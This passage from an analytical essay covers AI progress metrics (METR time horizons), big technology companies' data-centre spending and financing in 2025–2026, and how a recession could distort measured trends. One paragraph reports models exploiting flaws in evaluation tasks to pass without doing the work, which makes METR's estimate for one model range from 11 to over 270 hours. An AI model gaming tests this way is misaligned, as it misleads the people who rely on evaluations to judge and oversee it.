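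A bend in the past should be easier to detect than one in the future. The re-analysis mentions a visible kink in the older data but does not fit a model with one. Korenblit added a curve with a single break to the same kind of model and found a break in early 2024, after which ability rose almost eight times as fast. He still calls the result "a lean, not a clear win", because a straight line did nearly as well. Epoch AI's comparison of four measures gave firmer evidence of the acceleration.

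### When the tasks run out

Results from new models should eventually show which of these curves fits better, provided that METR can still measure the models' time horizons. To estimate a 20-hour horizon well, METR needs many tasks that take people about 20 hours and that the model completes about half the time. Kwa and colleagues explain that such tasks are expensive to build, because people have to work through them and realistic long projects often need a human grader.

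The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. These estimates can be far off. In a comment on the re-analysis, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

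Even measured times are uncertain for long tasks. METR counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks people often failed in more than half of their attempts. Kwa and colleagues think this makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, so METR may be underestimating the pace of progress. When they applied their method to people paid to work for up to eight hours, the time horizon was about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because many people gave up early for tasks that paid better.

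A simple calculation shows what happens as a model nears full marks. In METR's formula, the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success on a task of length t are h/t, so

h = t × (successes / failures)

A slope of 1 also makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues found. For simplicity, suppose that METR estimated the horizon from the 31 long tasks alone and each took exactly eight hours.

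| Tasks solved out of 31 | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 | 9 hours |
| 24 | 27 hours |
| 27 | 54 hours |
| 28 | 75 hours |
| 29 | 116 hours |
| 30 | 240 hours |

Near the bottom of the table, one more success can double the horizon. A doubling equals about four months of progress at the pace of recent years, yet it can depend on a single task that might have had a faulty scoring program. A model that solved all 31 tasks would have no finite estimate. METR's actual calculation also includes shorter tasks and tasks longer than eight hours. These make the estimate more stable, but they cannot replace long tasks that the model fails.

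The horizon can also shoot up because of how it is defined, regardless of the number of tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system able to do everything human experts can, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. Even if systems' ability kept rising at the same pace, the curve would turn steeply upward on a logarithmic scale as they approached that point.

Using the 80% horizon doesn't reliably avoid the problem, although it stays within the range of the tasks for longer. The re-analysis put it far below METR's values, at less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with METR's 15 minutes or so. A similar statistical model by the METR statistician gave values about twice METR's for recent AI models. The estimates differ mainly in how they treat tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty. That choice moves the whole series up or down but affects the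 growth rate much less, so it matters more for judging what a model can do today than for finding a bend.

Cheating is more of a problem for anyone looking for a turning point, because it affects individual models. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a task to pass without doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if such runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these estimates robust. The lowest would mean that the time horizon had been flat since Opus 4.6 in February, while the highest would mean that it had doubled more than four times in four months, a steeper rise than any METR had recorded.

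## The data-centre spending of 2025 and 2026

Companies report their spending every quarter, so the money behind AI is easier to measure than the abilities of the models. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. In the spring of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more. Spending cannot grow at this rate for long, because it would soon take up a large part of the economy. Whether it can stay at its present level is less certain, and depends on how much customers will pay for what the data centres produce.

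### How much the companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, recorded how the four companies' plans for 2026 changed during the year:

| Planned capex for 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
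| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft blamed its October cut on late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, so the cut was not a sign of weak demand. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach $1 trillion that year, and Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Those figures are 37% and 59% above the middle of the October range, so even these forecasts imply slower growth than the 78% of 2026.

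Other companies also build data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total AI capital spending will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of world output.

People disagree about how much this spending adds to American economic growth. The four companies' capex rose by about $320 billion in 2026, or 1% of US GDP, which would add a full percentage point to growth if all of it went to domestic production. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imported equipment after counting it as investment. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment. If all four companies divided their spending the same way and imported all of that equipment, the direct contribution would be about 0.35 percentage points. The true figure also depends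 on how much they build abroad and whether they crowd out other construction.

### The case that it is a burst

The economist Servaas Storm of Delft University of Technology believes that the investment must fail. His paper *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) reports that companies planned to spend more than $5 trillion on data centres between 2026 and 2030. He expects customers to pay too little for services he considers modest, and Chinese competition to push prices down further. Companies would then have to borrow heavily to buy chips that might be obsolete in two or three years, and would still owe the money afterwards.

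Storm also expects physical shortages. Suppliers of transformers, turbines and copper wire cannot expand quickly, and new data centres wait a long time for a grid connection. He thinks these delays could increase the time to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more. He argues that bigger models already bring diminishing returns, because they match patterns without any proper model of the world.

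A year later, parts of this argument look weak. Epoch AI still estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, and the best models have kept improving by about 14 points a year on the ECI. Storm also wrote that the cost of running models was rising faster than revenue, but this was no longer true of Anthropic in 2026. His prediction of heavy borrowing has held up much better.

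High share prices are weaker evidence for a burst. The price of the S&P 500 index, divided by its companies' average earnings over ten years, has been above 30 since December 2023 and passed 40 in November 2025. Storm lists five earlier periods above 30 and notes that prices fell by at least 20% after each. But an investor who sold in December 2023 would have missed two years of large gains, so the ratio is little help with timing. Prices can also fall while the underlying business does well, as in the telecoms crash.

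### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company applied to list its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. For the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). US rules require an auditor to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus, but not the figures for part of a year.

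Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from almost 150% to 47%, though 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. In October a source told Reuters that the company had told investors its revenue was $50 billion a year and projected that it would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion. If both reports use the same definition, at least one is wrong. OpenAI declined to comment. These are annualised figures, which companies usually calculate by multiplying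 a recent month's revenue by twelve, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them.

Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Adding $50 to $70 billion for OpenAI gives $118 to $138 billion a year, about a sixth of the four companies' planned capex. That looks like strong support for Storm, but OpenAI and Anthropic use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI compares companies by converting their chips into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power:

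| End of 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold so far | about 20 million |
| Chips in operation | 12–16 million |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the chips in operation. With xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, but the gap between these shares and the total is large. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and other companies rent chips to run freely available models or do research in biology. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue with all data-centre spending therefore includes the cost of many chips that the two companies don't use.

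### Revenue against depreciation

Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company expects to use it, and the yearly share is called depreciation. The data centre therefore does not have to earn back its full cost in the year the company pays for it. If revenue does not cover depreciation and running costs, the investment loses money.

Alphabet depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years, and data centres over seven to 40 years. The table applies Alphabet's split of 65% equipment and 35% data centres to all four companies. The assumed life is 20 years for data centres and either six or three years for equipment. Three years is the longer of Storm's two figures.

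| Working life of equipment | Yearly depreciation on 2025 capex | Yearly depreciation on 2026 capex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $52 billion | $92 billion | $144 billion |
| 3 years | $96 billion | $171 billion | $267 billion |

The best available comparison is with revenue from cloud computing, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud and by 39% to $46 billion at Amazon Web Services, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that revenue at Microsoft's Azure rose by 48% to $33.2 billion. The combined increase from a year earlier was $39 billion, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

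The increase would slightly exceed two years' worth of new depreciation if equipment lasts six years, but would fall far short if it lasts three. Both comparisons are inexact because cloud revenue must also pay for electricity and staff, and some of its growth has nothing to do with AI. On the other hand, many of the chips bought in 2026 are not yet generating revenue, and cloud revenue excludes what the companies gain from better advertising. Even so, the current figures are close enough to break-even that the result could depend on how long the chips last.

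Chips can stop being worth running long before they break. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement in performance per dollar, 49% a year, a new chip can do the work of a two-year-old chip for 45% of the old chip's original price (1/1.49²), and the work of a three-year-old chip for 30%. A company that depreciates its chips over six years still values a three-year-old chip at half of what it paid. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. By this calculation, Storm is wrong to treat chips as worthless after three years, but the companies overvalue them in their accounts unless a shortage keeps old chips valuable.

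### Use of the installed capacity

There was a shortage of computing capacity in 2026. Google says that customers want more capacity than it can supply, but telecoms executives made similar claims in 2000, so rental prices are better evidence. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, which would not happen if data centres stood empty. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which opened in 2024, and part of a newer one, for up to $15 billion a year. Many of the chips in these data centres were already at or near the age at which Storm expected them to become obsolete.

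At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents had been sold but were not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes one or two quarters to install. When sales grow this fast, even a short delay leaves a large share of all chips ever sold waiting to be installed, so the gap is not evidence of a glut.

A glut could still develop after companies stop increasing their orders, because the installed stock keeps growing as long as new chips arrive faster than old ones retire. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were sold that year. If sales had stayed at 13 million a year and no chips had retired, the stock would have grown by another 67% in 2026 and 40% in 2027. Demand for computing power would have to grow just as fast to keep rents from falling.

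Chips can also be heavily used without bringing in much revenue. Free ChatGPT users occupy chips, and OpenAI told investors that cutting the price of its cheaper models had increased their use. Rents show that AI developers want the chips at today's prices, but they don't show whether the developers can afford them.

### Cash flow and borrowed money

Until recently the four largest companies paid for their data centres from their own profits. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex, and when it is negative a company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives most of these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

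| Company | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | 207.3 | −26.1 |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion. The totals in the table imply that the four businesses generated about $181 billion in cash in the quarter, enough to cover 87% of their capex. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that cash generated would cover nearly the same share, leaving $163 billion to be funded from other sources.

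Most of that cash comes from advertising, online shopping and older software, so it shows that the companies can pay but is little evidence of what AI earns. Growth in those businesses has also begun to slow. Google's search revenue growth fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, partly because people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links and advertisements. The Business Times reports that Amazon's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate since the company began publishing the figure separately.

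The companies have therefore turned to investors for money. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24. In June Alphabet increased its planned share offerings to $84.75 billion. In October Meta announced plans to raise $97.5 billion, $60 billion of it through a share programme that would not start before 2027, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

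Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because shareholders cannot demand their money back. But the companies have also promised to pay for equipment and buildings that do not yet appear in their capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had yet to begin. Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending. If demand for AI is lower than expected, these contracts will make it hard to cut spending quickly.

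Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, are in a weaker position because they have no older business to draw on. Interest rates in the United States rose in late summer, and on 5 November the yearly cost of insuring the debt of the neocloud CoreWeave against default reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or 12.7% of the sum insured, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街连夜找“安全带* (2026). If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a yearly default risk of

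12.7% / (1 − 0.4) = 21%

and a 65% risk over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking it on. Even so, borrowing at such rates is very expensive for a company that buys chips on credit.

The record came during a sharp fall in share prices. Lee reports in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* that the Nasdaq 100 index lost 6.4% in a day after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors feared that politicians would restrict data-centre construction, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Part of the fall therefore reflected concern about whether companies would be allowed to build data centres, rather than about the returns on them.

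Two weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. But prospective buyers had cut their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the sell-off. In November 2026 investors still gave large sums to a company with fast-growing revenue, though on less generous terms, while lenders charged an indebted neocloud heavily.

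### Where the customers get their money

Revenue is good evidence of demand only if customers can keep paying. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer reports $10 billion in new funding, although no user of AI has paid anything. Critics call this circular finance. The arrangement works if users later pay the developer enough for it to keep buying chips, but until then it makes demand look stronger than it is.

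Such deals are common. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares, it also raised $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The three chip companies also showed interest in up to $5 billion of Meta's offering, only about 5% of the total.

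Anthropic's accounts help show how much of its spending investors paid for. In the first half of 2025 its computing costs were 201% of revenue, so customers could have covered at most half of them. A year later they were 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the business generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and had capital expenditure of only $482 million. The headline loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's own valuation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. Investors' money had therefore paid for only a small part of the chips it had used by then.

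OpenAI expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in during 2026, so investors' money still pays some of its suppliers. Anthropic may also need more money from investors. Tully counts $630 billion of Anthropic contracts for computing power, and the company must pay for 70% of that whether it uses the capacity or not. A broader tally by The New York Times reaches $807 billion over about ten years, though some of those agreements are conditional. Spread evenly, that would be $81 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $147 billion, slightly more than twice its third-quarter rate. It could reach that if growth continues, but the contracts would be a heavy burden if growth stopped now.

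Anthropic's revenue also depends on where its customers get their money. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company has warned that large customers could cut their spending. But more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 in a year, according to Financial Express. These are mostly established businesses that pay from their own earnings. In September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then, even though some had left.

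A company can pay for AI services from its earnings and still gain little from them. Its managers may be experimenting, or afraid of falling behind competitors, and could cut the budget if profits do not improve. Anthropic's revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it, so Storm's doubts about the value of the services are hard to dismiss.

### A growth rate the economy cannot sustain

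The 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 in the computing power of new chips, divided by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar, gives

2.5/1.49 = 1.68

so spending on chips has risen by about 68% a year. This agrees well with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the largest companies' capex has grown by about 70% a year.

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster still, about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed computing power tripled in 2025. The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years.

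After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow by a factor of roughly 2.7 (4/1.49) each year. The table starts from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027 and compares that growth with the recent rate of 70%. For simplicity, it holds US GDP at the $33 trillion implied by Epoch AI's figures.

| Year | Capex growing 70% a year | Share of US GDP | Capex growing 2.7-fold a year | Share of US GDP |
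|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 3% | $1.0 trillion | 3% |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 5% | $2.7 trillion | 8% |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | 9% | $7.2 trillion | 22% |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | 15% | $19 trillion | 58% |

Some of the money would come from other countries, and GDP will grow. But even at the slower rate, AI spending would reach 15% of American output within three years, and a share that large would have to come out of consumption or other investment. Epoch AI concludes that spending can keep growing this fast only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise spending growth must slow within a few years, even if every data centre built so far turns out to be profitable.

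Spending could then level off without collapsing, but only if revenue kept rising for some time. When a company spends the same amount every year, its yearly depreciation gradually approaches that amount, because each year's purchases replace what has worn out. If spending held steady at $1 trillion a year, customers would eventually have to pay more than that each year to cover depreciation, electricity and staff. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together currently take in about $440 billion a year, including revenue from services that have nothing to do with AI.

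## What a recession would do to the measured trends

While spending on AI and the abilities of AI models rise steadily together, nobody can tell how much of the progress depends on the spending. A recession that cut spending would help answer that question, but it would also distort the measured trends for years, because the stock of computing power keeps growing after chip orders fall, and models appear long after companies order the chips to train them.

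### Progress from money and progress from time

Suppose the ECI record rises for two reasons. Some progress comes with time, whatever anyone spends, and adds a points a year. The rest comes from training compute, C, and adds b points for each unit of ln C. If compute grows fivefold a year, ln C rises by 1.61 a year, so

points gained per year = a + 1.61·b

Very different values of a and b give the same 15 points a year:

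| a | b | Points a year if compute grows fivefold | Points a year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 7.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 9.3 | 15 | 0 |

More years of fivefold growth in compute would not help distinguish between the rows, because they all predict the same scores for those years. Their predictions differ only once compute grows at a different rate.

Cause and effect can also run in both directions, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute. Economists have the same problem with factories, where unit costs usually fall as experience, meaning total output to date, increases. Suppose that costs fall by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, while demand grows by 10% a year plus another 1% for every 1% drop in price. Output and experience then grow by about 20% a year. An economist who compares experience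 with costs would conclude that each 1% increase in experience cuts costs by 0.5%, although experience has no effect in this example.

### American factories in the Second World War

To separate the two effects, researchers need a case in which output rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Military need determined what the factories made, and a government review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time.

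Ford's M-20 armoured car is one example. Production reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Total output to date was still rising, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues collected three datasets, one of them partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. For each, they estimated how much the monthly change in cost depended on growth in experience and how much on a constant trend over time.

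| Data | Number of series | Average fall per month | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products, at two dates each | 523 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 10 | 0.8% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. In the first dataset, each doubling of experience cut the labour needed by about 14%.

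The contract prices are the weakest evidence. With a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was wide. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much of each product factories had made before the war. Other plausible guesses tended to give time a larger share, up to about 70%. Monthly figures for research spending on each product were not available, so some of the apparent effect of experience may come from research that grew along with production.

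The equal split can't be applied directly to AI, because wartime factories mostly turned out large numbers of a fixed design, while AI developers replace their designs several times a year. But the study does show that settling the question for AI would require a sharp change in spending for reasons unrelated to how well the technology was doing. A recession that began elsewhere in the economy would come close to that. A crash caused by disappointment with AI would not, because the disappointment could cause both the lower spending and the slower progress.

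### A model in which progress follows compute

Until such evidence exists, forecasters have to assume how progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A measures algorithmic progress. If A doubles, developers get as much from their compute as they used to get from twice the amount. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research:

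A′ ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to it, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, that rate settles down once A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and then

growth of A = (λ/β) × (growth of E)

If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute, both grow as fast as the total. The time horizon therefore grows at the rate

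growth of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β) × (growth of total compute)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues take it as a fact that the horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The factor linking them must then have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

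The rule implies that models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when both compute and time horizon are on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the variation over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided the compute between model size and training data. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long.

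The largest models fell somewhat below the line, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. If extra compute does bring diminishing returns, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two years in their main forecast.

That forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, whereas they would reach that point in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

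These dates now look too late. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but by February 2026 the best model had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, would take fewer than four more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen by the spring of 2027, before the planned slowdown begins. The faster progress since 2024 also casts doubt on the rule itself. Growth in the time horizon sped up while training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so the factor linking them was probably not constant. Proportionality could still hold with a higher factor, but a forecaster couldn't be sure that the factor would stay the same.

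### Research by AI systems

The model also assumes that only computing power limits research, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their results hold only until such a process begins.

An appendix adds researchers to the equation, using estimates for OpenAI that give labour a weight of 67% in research and experimental compute 33%. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which means a few hundred more employees each year. If that continued, it would make little difference: halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

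AI systems that do researchers' work could add much more research labour. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same estimates imply that effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold each year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate. A single doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough, because the gain would have to recur every year. AI research assistants also run on the chips that have become scarcer, but they could still make progress less dependent on compute if better methods let each chip do more research. As METR's work at Anthropic showed, it is still unclear whether help from AI is a one-time gain or will keep growing.

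### When spending stops growing

A recession could slow the growth of computing power just by keeping AI spending from rising. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power installed and companies add 100 more every year. The stock grows by 100% in the first year, from 100 to 200, then by 50%, to 300, and then by 33%, to 400. The growth rate falls by two thirds in two years, even though spending never falls. If each unit lasted five years, the stock would stop growing at 500.

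Better chips soften this effect. If the same money buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the stock grows by 100%, 75% and 64% in the first three years, and the rate then falls towards 49%. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown 3.55-fold a year and that such a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If developers cannot raise that much and budgets stop rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve. Under the proportional rule, a time horizon that doubles every four months would then double every 15 months. A commenter expects chip production to keep expanding and suggests growth of 1.56-fold a year, which gives a doubling time of 11 months.

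A full cycle of boom, recession and recovery produces several misleading signals in a row. In the following example, installed computing power starts at 100 units, the time horizon is always proportional to it, and chips do not improve or wear out.

| Year | Units added | Units installed at the end | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 50% | 21 months |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 100% | 12 months |
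| 3 | 300 | 600 | 100% | 12 months |
| 4 | 150 | 750 | 25% | 37 months |
| 5 | 150 | 900 | 20% | 46 months |
| 6 | 450 | 1,350 | 50% | 21 months |
| 7 | 675 | 2,025 | 50% | 21 months |

In years 2 and 3 the time horizon grows much faster and the line on a logarithmic chart turns upward, so the boom can be mistaken for take-off. In year 4 the yearly gain halves, as it would after the inflection point of an S-curve. A forecaster who put the inflection in the middle of year 3, when the stock was about 450, would expect a ceiling of twice that, 900. The level reaches 900 at the end of year 5, so the forecast would seem to have come true, but two years later the level is more than twice that ceiling.

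The recovery only returns growth to its year 1 rate, but the fall in doubling time from 46 months to 21 can look like a knee. A chart that starts in year 4 would not show the earlier rate.

In this example, the technology's response to computing power never changes, so plotting the time horizon against installed units instead of years would put all seven points on one straight line. A real ceiling or a new method would bend that line. Redrawing the chart against compute is therefore a way to test whether a funding cycle explains a change of pace, as far as developers' published figures allow.

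### Delays between orders and models

Even that comparison can mislead if it pairs this year's models with this year's spending. Epoch AI uses the term lead time for the period between planning a new AI model and releasing it. In an analysis from 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the size of the investment:

| Main task | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
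| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold rise in computing power adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to wait for the results of one step before paying for the next, so longer lead times would slow growth even without a recession. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing power at the time, and its yearly spending had grown 2.2-fold. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accumulated delays would move the date to about 2035.

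The estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a tenfold rise might add only four months. Investors also might not wait, since in 2026 they paid for new data centres before they knew what earlier ones could earn.

Delays of this length can lead people to misdate a change of pace. In a hypothetical recession, orders for data centres fall in January 2027 and recover two years later. Data centres open two years after they are ordered, and the first models to use them appear a year after that.

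| | Slows down | Speeds up again |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| New data centres | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| New models | January 2030 | January 2032 |

During 2027 and 2028, spending is low but models keep improving quickly, which looks like proof that AI progress no longer depends on money. Progress slows in 2030, after spending has been rising for a year, so observers may blame a technical limit. When progress picks up in 2032, they may credit whatever method is new that year.

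The real delay could well be longer or shorter. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if developers stopped adding computing power and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because developers would learn to use what they had more efficiently. Developers can also move chips from other work to training, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after investment slowed.

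The technology slump of 2022 shows the same delay. Share prices and venture funding fell sharply that year, but OpenAI still trained GPT-4 and, on 30 November, released ChatGPT. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, so the slump had little effect on what it could build that year. A comparison of funding and products in 2022 alone would have shown them moving in opposite directions.

The acceleration of 2024 is unlikely to have been just a recovery from that slump. A delayed effect of the slump would have appeared in about 2023 and 2024, and the ECI record did rise slowly between March 2023 and June 2024, by only 3 points a year. But if the slump had slowed the models by limiting their computing power, the compute estimates should show a dip as well. Training compute for leading language models instead grew about fivefold a year throughout.

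### How much a crash would slow AI

By the end of November 2026, AI shares had crashed, but spending plans had not. The Nasdaq fell 10% in one week, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). The Indian broker JM Financial reported that an index of US chip makers was 40% below its peak, while the broader S&P 500 was only 8% below (NDTV Profit, *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*, 2026). The broker still reported forecasts that the four largest US cloud companies would raise their capital expenditure by 28% in 2027, to $935 billion. If chips improve at their usual rate, 28% more money would buy 1.9 times as much new computing power as the year before. That is slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth, but far from a halt.

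A deeper crash could change those plans. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that if AI is a bubble, its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession", probably worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom, with high unemployment for several years.

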